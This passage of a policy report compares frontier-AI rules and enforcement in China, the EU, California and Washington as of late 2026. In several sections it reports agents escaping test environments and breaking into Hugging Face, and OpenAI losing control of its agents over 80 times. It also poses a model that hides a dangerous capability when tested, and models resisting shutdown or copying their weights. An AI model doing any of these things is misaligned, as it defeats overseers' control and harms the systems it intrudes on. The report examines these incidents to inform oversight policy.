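Comments closed on 15 November, and the additions still appear to be a draft. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state-media commentary, reports only that the consultation had ended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes the additions as a proposed amendment. The bans, licences and exemptions may therefore change before they take effect.

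### A control on transfer abroad

The draft controls whether technology leaves China. It does not require a developer to test a model, reduce its risks or keep it off the domestic market. The table shows how the ministry would treat one model with 2.4 trillion parameters, assuming none of the prohibited entries applies.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model only in China | Outside the controls |
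| Sells foreigners access through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |

This order makes little sense as protection against catastrophe. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one foreign bank, whose identity and purpose officials could check, but only an automatic licence to release them to everyone, including criminals and that same bank.

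The order makes more sense as industrial policy. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) observes that the draft separates underlying capabilities, such as model weights, from the products and services built on them. Chinese companies can keep selling services abroad while the state oversees transfers of the technology itself. Open release is an exception because the government wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models. ChinaTalk classes the frontier-model entry as mainly intellectual property protection.

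The ministry's spokesperson also gave safety reasons, mentioning attacks by non-state actors and the need to keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting tools for malicious code fits that explanation well, since it has no automatic licence for open release. But it would not cover a Chinese criminal who used the same tool at home, which other laws would have to address.

The draft proposal may already be changing what companies release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen without weights. The timing suggests a connection, but these companies also had other motives. American laboratories had already restricted their most capable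 hacking models, and Z.ai had carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the announcement.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the gap at about a year. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. The figures differ partly because researchers use different tests and compare different models.

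These figures predate the strong Chinese models of 2026, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap that summer. Comparing release dates also understates the gap, because closed laboratories use new models internally before releasing them. But a general benchmark could hide a dangerous skill in which an open model has already caught up.

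The lag between closed and open-weight models limits what a rule aimed only at the leading developers can achieve. Suppose a closed model becomes able, in January 2027, to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Its developer can add filters and watch for suspicious users. But if the lag is three to eight months, a downloadable model with the same ability would appear between April and September, so those precautions would only delay the danger.

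Governments could still use that delay to strengthen the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and software companies could use it to repair flaws that a new hacking model had found. Officials would learn from the leading laboratories' reports which dangers to prepare for. Changing the law would take longer. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect 19 months after the legislature passed it. If a state learned of a new danger only when a closed model came out, it would probably not have new rules in place before the open equivalent arrived.

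The lag also weakens the European rules, because a model's risk under them depends partly on comparison with other models. Each strong open release makes it easier for another provider to argue that its own model adds little risk. That argument is logical for a single company's decision, but a series of such decisions can raise the total danger considerably. Developers cannot make the same argument under California's exclusion for public information.

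### Arguments over open release

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can inspect a model only if they have its weights. Researchers who have them don't need permission to look for hidden behaviour, repeat a company's tests or study how safeguards fail. The 2025 experiment on filtered data relied on this kind of access. Inspection is still limited because nobody can read billions of parameters like source code, and developers who publish weights often keep the training data secret.

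Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 intrusion. A hospital or a small government can also run an open model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

The third argument for open models is competition. They reduce costs and give customers an alternative to a handful of American firms. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses use Chinese models and would face uncertainty if future releases stopped. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 strengthens the case for a model that no foreign government can switch off, though users of open models still rely on the developer for the next version.

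The main objection is that release is irreversible, while knowledge of a model's dangers grows over time. If testing misses a dangerous skill before launch, the resulting problem is temporary for a hosted model but permanent for an open one. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike has already found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That figure does not measure the model's added risk, which depends on how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

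How much open models help defenders compared with attackers also varies by field. An open model that finds a software flaw helps the software's owner as well as the attacker, and the owner can often install a fix within days. A model that helps someone modify a virus gives doctors no comparable advantage, because vaccines take months to develop and distribute. The argument that open models help defenders is therefore much stronger for cyber risk than for biological risk, and a single rule for all open models will be wrong for one of these risks.

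Companies can limit the harm from misjudging a model's safety by offering it on their own servers first and publishing the weights some months later. Outside testers would have time to find dangerous skills, and software owners could repair the flaws the model exposed. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training offered a good balance of cost and effect but could not eliminate the risk. Doing both would delay publication of the weights by a few months in a market where open models compete partly on speed of release, and none of the three regimes requires that delay.

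## Who enforces the rules, and with what powers and expertise

By May 2026 the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, and still had no access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it cannot compel any company to cooperate. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect three months later, so it had little leverage. The British institute presumably had staff who could tell Anthropic something useful about its own model. Enforcement depends on such expertise as well as legal powers, and few public bodies have both.

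### The Commission's powers since August

The AI Office's mildest power is the information request under Article 91 of the AI Act. A request is binding on the provider and must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The provider must then give access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

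Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set this condition for withdrawal, but a provider could challenge a withdrawal order in the EU's courts, which would ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

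A provider that breaks the rules deliberately or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if it ignores an information request, refuses access for an evaluation or disobeys an order. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A regulator therefore has to check a model's release date as well as its developer's name, as the news site Arab48 points out.

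### Two rounds of questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August to two groups of companies. It asked the first group, which included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, how they protect their models, use external evaluators and monitor models after release. The second group was more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

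Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said during a visit to Lisbon that the Office had followed up on 6 November with specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

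Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires. But the Office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This limits any power to demand information, because a company can only hand over what it has noticed. She said the Commission could open investigations, but did not announce one.

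The questions also concern models still in development. Many of the escapes happened during tests, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face had never been on the market. By asking about such incidents, the Commission is acting as though its authority begins before release. Virkkunen has said that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48, but no court has yet ruled on that view.

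### The AI Office's staff and testers

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. Only one of the Office's five original units focuses on safety, and the others cover areas such as research, innovation and the rest of the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing CBRN, cyber, loss-of-control and manipulation risks.

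The Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can warn the Office about a model, which may lead to an evaluation. But the panel advises rather than testing models itself, and experts who have never had access to a model have little to base a warning on.

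The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The environments must be secure because testing could expose a copy of a model without its safeguards, which would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. In May, when OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, a Commission spokesman could not give details of how the EU would protect the model. The Office has a legal right to test models, but until the environments are ready it depends largely on companies and contractors to do so.

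### California's penalties and the offices behind them

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a false statement the law forbids, fail to report an incident or depart from their own safety framework. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must still publish a transparency report with each new model, but this penalty does not apply if they fail to.

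The law does not let any state official test a model or order its withdrawal. Cal OES, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports from the companies but cannot fine them.

Earlier drafts of the law gave the state more control. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis.

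Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would help his lawyers understand the material a company gives them, but a few specialists could not evaluate every new frontier model.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. The Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. Penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars, according to Fortune, but only the state can sue to impose them.

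### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, but on other grounds. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announces the case, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's rule on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

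The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state claims that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and local governments in California have used this doctrine against makers of lead paint. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

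These laws suit the state's purpose better than SB 53. To use SB 53's reporting duty, Bonta would have had to show that an attack without injuries met its narrow definition of an incident, and winning would have brought only a penalty. Under the general laws he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains. The disadvantage is that a judge would have to decide how a laboratory should run its experiments, with help from expert witnesses chosen by the two sides.

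According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is nearly twice the 44 incidents METR documented across the industry, though the two counts use different definitions. The state learned of it through an investigation that also included subpoenas, not through SB 53's public disclosures.

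But the subpoenas apparently produced little detail. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had worked openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

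Bonta may also have a third source of authority. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement on security. The agreement includes an internal committee that reviews each model and can halt a release. This is a stronger internal check than SB 53 requires, but it covers only OpenAI, and the committee's members depend on the company's staff for information.

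### Verifiers and auditors

Two Californian laws from September 2026 are meant to increase the supply of outside experts. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. Newsom approved it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, says it takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and will convene working groups on safety standards.

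The framework is voluntary, though a developer might hire a verifier to reassure customers, insurers or a court. The incentive to take part is weakest for companies with the most to hide, and McNerney's statement mentions no penalty for staying out.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, concerns the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The July 2025 version let auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency and let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the scheme (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). A register would help buyers identify auditors with a record of misconduct, but it would not show whether an auditor can detect a model that hides its abilities.

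An earlier version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that a state law requires an independent auditor to carry out, according to a California Assembly analysis. If the final text keeps this definition, the law will have little effect on frontier models at first, because SB 53 requires no audits. The annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028 may increase demand for auditors.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote after the lawsuit that there were not yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. He also wants the legislature to fund the state agencies properly, and notes that hiring will take time. Wiblin favours much stronger regulation, but the shortage of evaluators complicates his case. If California required audits now, the first auditors would probably be inexperienced or come from the companies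 they audit.

### Federal investigators and testers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating the industry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the inquiry covers several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

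In August a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI about its test procedures, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states are suing the company over harm from its chatbots. Those suits concern children, medical advice and suicide, which fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

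The federal government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It has no regulatory powers and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements.

CAISI has shown that this arrangement can work. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for users. An attacker who combined them with a technique for manipulating the agent could, in about half of attempts, take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. But the company wanted to know about these weaknesses. A finding that a profitable model should stay off the market would be a harder test of the arrangement.

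An evaluator needs no permission to test a model with public weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that the most secure one complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The Commerce Department presented the results as a sign of American superiority, which is a reason to seek a second evaluation. Still, the tests show that a government can learn a good deal about a Chinese company's open models without having authority over the company.

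### China: strong control over services, weaker tests for catastrophe

In China, the CAC has most of the legal power. It decides whether a provider completes its filing, and it can summon company managers, order corrections and have services suspended or removed. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, providers must cooperate with inspections, explain the sources and labelling of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give officials technical support. Since January 2026, the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law has been 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), though a suspension can cost a chatbot company far more.

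The CAC uses these powers often. In the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, which began in April 2025, it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of more than 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content. The targets included apps that make nude images of real people, unregistered services, poorly managed training data and missing labels on AI-made content. The publicly known cases against AI services have concerned content, labelling, filing or data, and none is known to have been based on a model's ability to help build weapons or escape human control.

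Chinese institutions do study such risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models in areas including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a "red line", the laboratory's term for an unacceptable risk, but the researchers could not rule out that most models had passed the lower warning level for biological and chemical risks. Some of China's leading research institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, which represents the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes.

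The CAC has technical bodies, including the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT-CC, which released the Governance Framework together with TC260. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China still lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and described the measurement of AI safety as immature everywhere. Chinese testers may have improved since then, but officials still admitted gaps to CCTV News in September 2026.

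China's main difficulty is that the standard assessment for filing doesn't test whether a model can help with pathogens, even though Shanghai's researchers can run such tests and the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market. If the CAC added such a test, China could have a working system for catastrophic risk fairly quickly, at least for public services. The change would need no new law, only a revised standard and the decision to enforce it.

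### What a breach would cost OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful example because it faces questions from Brussels and a lawsuit in California. Press reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. A Commission fine based on that year could not exceed 3 per cent of that, or $390 million, which is roughly eleven days of revenue. The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which will be much higher.

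If OpenAI failed to report an incident in California, broke its own safety framework and published a false statement about it, a court might treat these as three violations. The maximum penalty under SB 53 would then be $3 million, about two hours of OpenAI's revenue. To match the maximum EU fine, the state would have to prove 390 violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

In the Hugging Face lawsuit, the state has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, which is less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. Courts can count violations differently in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the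 company had sent out a very large number of misleading communications. At $5,000 per violation for the two OpenAI defendants together, the state would need 78,000 violations to reach $390 million.

| Route | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, maximum | 3% of $13 billion | $390 million |
| SB 53, three violations | 3 × $1 million | $3 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation per incident | 80 × 2 × $2,500 | $400,000 |
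| China's Cybersecurity Law, maximum for one case | 10 million yuan | About $1.4 million |

A large fine deters a company only if it expects to pay. The Commission has fined companies under other laws, including Google, which it fined a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, according to etailment. SB 53's penalties are too small to change the plans of a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. They probably matter mainly for reputation, since a proven violation would embarrass the company and help other claimants. In the lawsuit, a court order on testing or the loss of profits would matter far more than the listed penalties.

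### Who could find a hidden capability

Suppose a new model can explain why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing, but answers badly whenever it recognises a test. An ordinary set of questions would miss this ability. To find it, testers would need virologists, enough time for long tasks, a version of the model without the usual refusals, and preferably its training records and written reasoning.

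The developer has all of these or can buy them, so it has by far the best chance of finding a problem, but it may prefer not to look too hard. Government testers invited by the company, such as the British institute or CAISI, are the next most likely to find one. They can draw on colleagues with classified knowledge of weapons, which private evaluators usually lack. The company can still restrict what they see and end a voluntary arrangement.

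Among regulators in the three jurisdictions, only the EU's AI Office has an explicit legal right to test the model itself for this kind of danger. It would first have to suspect a problem, secure access and recruit virologists, and the model might be on sale in the meantime. If the Office had only the API access that customers get, the model might refuse its questions and appear safe. The Office therefore needs to insist on a version with minimal safeguards, which Article 92 appears broad enough to allow.

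Insiders could speed up investigations. Verdict reports that the European Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, and California's SB 53 protects safety staff who approach the authorities. An employee who knows that a model behaves differently when tested could tell the EU's AI Office what to look for. In California, the same tip would go to lawyers who can issue subpoenas but have no right to run the model. Unless the state can evaluate models itself, its officials can check whether a company followed its procedure but not whether the procedure was any good.

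### Who could stop a model

| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it test a model? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for the Commission | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, by right, but its test environments are unfinished | Yes, on the EU market |
| California Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena | No right under SB 53 | Only through a court |
| Cal OES | It receives the reports the law requires | No | No |
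| FTC | Yes, by compulsory demand | No general right | Only through an order or a court |
| CAISI | No | Yes, with the company's consent or if the weights are public | No |
| CAC | Yes, from public services | Yes, mainly for content | Yes, for services on the mainland |

The CAC could act fastest against a public chatbot because it can order a suspension without first going to court. The European Commission would have to build a case, hear the company and expect a legal challenge, though the threat of action alone might persuade a provider to delay a release. Neither regulator could recover an open-weight model from people who had already downloaded it.

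The US federal government has already stopped two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with its export-control directive of June 2026. Officials could use that power again, and the published safety rules do not govern when they do. Because the power concerns foreign access, it would be poorly suited to a danger confined to American users.

A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory is the hardest to stop. China's generative AI rules exempt it, and a European order to withdraw a product has no obvious effect on servers in San Francisco. California officials have proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns, but the legislature has yet to act. Bonta's lawsuit is unusual because it asks the court to restrain testing that OpenAI did before release. If he wins an injunction, a San Francisco judge would have more say over that part of OpenAI's work than Cal OES or the AI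 Office has exercised so far.

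## How durable the rules are politically

Every attempt in Washington to override SB 53 has failed so far, and California's next governor wants to make the state's rules stricter. The EU has postponed a large part of the AI Act but kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. China revises its guidance every year and still has no general AI law.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

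Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law, have repeatedly failed. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to use the budget bill to take funding from states that enforced AI regulations during the next ten years. A fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, proposed the amendment that removed the provision, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) by Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In March 2026 they considered adding it to a package of children's online safety bills (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

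Trump had also tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created the Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws. That review had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override state AI laws wherever they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

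### Why an executive order cannot displace a state statute

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution itself, treaties, and federal laws (chiefly acts of Congress) above state law. An executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal officials, can override a state statute only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. No act of Congress lets him set aside state rules on frontier models. In a 1986 case about telephone regulation, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency likewise cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to act.

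Congress can explicitly override state law. Courts can also infer an override when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so there is little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with.

The Justice Department and the companies can still go to court on other grounds. The FTC's theory is that a state requiring a developer to alter truthful output would force it to deceive customers, which violates the federal ban on deceptive practices. That theory hardly applies to SB 53, which requires the company to make disclosures and does not dictate the model's answers.

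A challenger could instead argue that California burdens trade between the states. The Supreme Court made this harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how pigs are confined, although farmers in other states supply nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Free speech is probably the better argument, because SB 53 makes companies publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. A court might be more lenient toward a requirement to publish factual accounts of safety tests.

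A lawsuit can also have political effects before a court decides it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated high-risk uses of AI. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC says the new law removes many of the original's safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the original law since they passed it, so the suits only partly explain the change.

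### The federal bills of 2026

In March the White House asked Congress for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen for three years state laws on how developers build models. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

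The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and the one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. Its terms, listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, are mostly stricter than SB 53's. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same, but a developer would have to report a theft of parameters or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Penalties would accrue daily, so a company that left its safety framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

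The bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each release and disclose incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed evaluator with continuous access to their records. The two upper tiers would not cover a laboratory with no revenue, however much it spent.

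An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days based on a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The sponsors say the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois, but those laws already exist, and a court could read "new" as covering only later ones. A state power to shut down a model falls outside these areas, so the clause's wording might block a California audit requirement but not a California shutdown order.

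Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own proposals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft that would let the government block a release that imminently threatened more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to test models before release but would not let it block them.

| Proposal | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
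|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Audits every six months | None among its reported terms | Freezes laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Annual audits; continuous evaluation of the largest developers | Yes, Secretary of Commerce | Bars new state duties in three areas |
| Trahan's rewrite (November) | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | No reported change | Overrides only weaker state laws |
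| Anthropic's draft bill | Testing and routine independent evaluation | Yes, before release | Not reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests before release; annual audits | No | Replaces state laws on the same risks |

None of these is law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Wiblin reported from contacts in Washington that preemption was effectively ruled out before then.

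Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over many Republicans or persuade Trump to sign.

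As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state law on frontier models, and SB 53 remains in force. A Democratic House is unlikely to pass the broad override that Trump wants, and he could veto a strict federal law that leaves the states free to go further. That stalemate protects the state laws for now. They also have some Republican defenders, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

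### California's proposed powers

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that had defeated their developers' security. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of the measures he requested resembled parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The agencies worked with four outside experts, and Newsom released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November.

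| Subject | SB 53, in force | Proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets binding minimum standards |
| Outside evaluation | The company describes how it uses third parties | State-licensed evaluators get full access and give the state unredacted findings |
| Incidents | 15 days, mostly only after harm | 48 hours for most reports, with any loss of control included |
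| Whistleblowers | Safety staff | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Stopping a model | No state power | Immediate emergency order |
| AI systems doing AI research | Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly reports on computing power, and a state power to cap it |

Everything in the right-hand column is a recommendation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

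The shutdown power goes further than the vetoed SB 1047, which only required developers to be able to stop their own models. Officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger passed.

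Companies would probably challenge an order issued without a prior hearing as a denial of due process. Courts have long let officials act first in emergencies if the owner can get a prompt hearing afterwards. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing. But judges would find it much harder to decide whether a model is about to escape than whether poultry is rotten, and a mistaken order could cut off millions of paying customers.

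Each company would also need a tested plan for shutting down its models. Wiblin explains that an evaluator would check whether the plan still worked if a model resisted shutdown or copied its parameters elsewhere.

The panel also wants to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under one option, state officials would assign evaluators to companies. The state could also revoke the licence of an evaluator who lacked independence or skill.

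The most unusual proposal, which concerns recursive self-improvement, would require developers to report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use to do AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for automated research. A 10% cap would cut that to 10,000, but if the company tripled its fleet, it could use 30,000 again. A cap on the share alone would therefore delay the research only until the company bought more chips. A company could also relabel automated research as ordinary testing, so Wiblin wants the law to define the activity closely.

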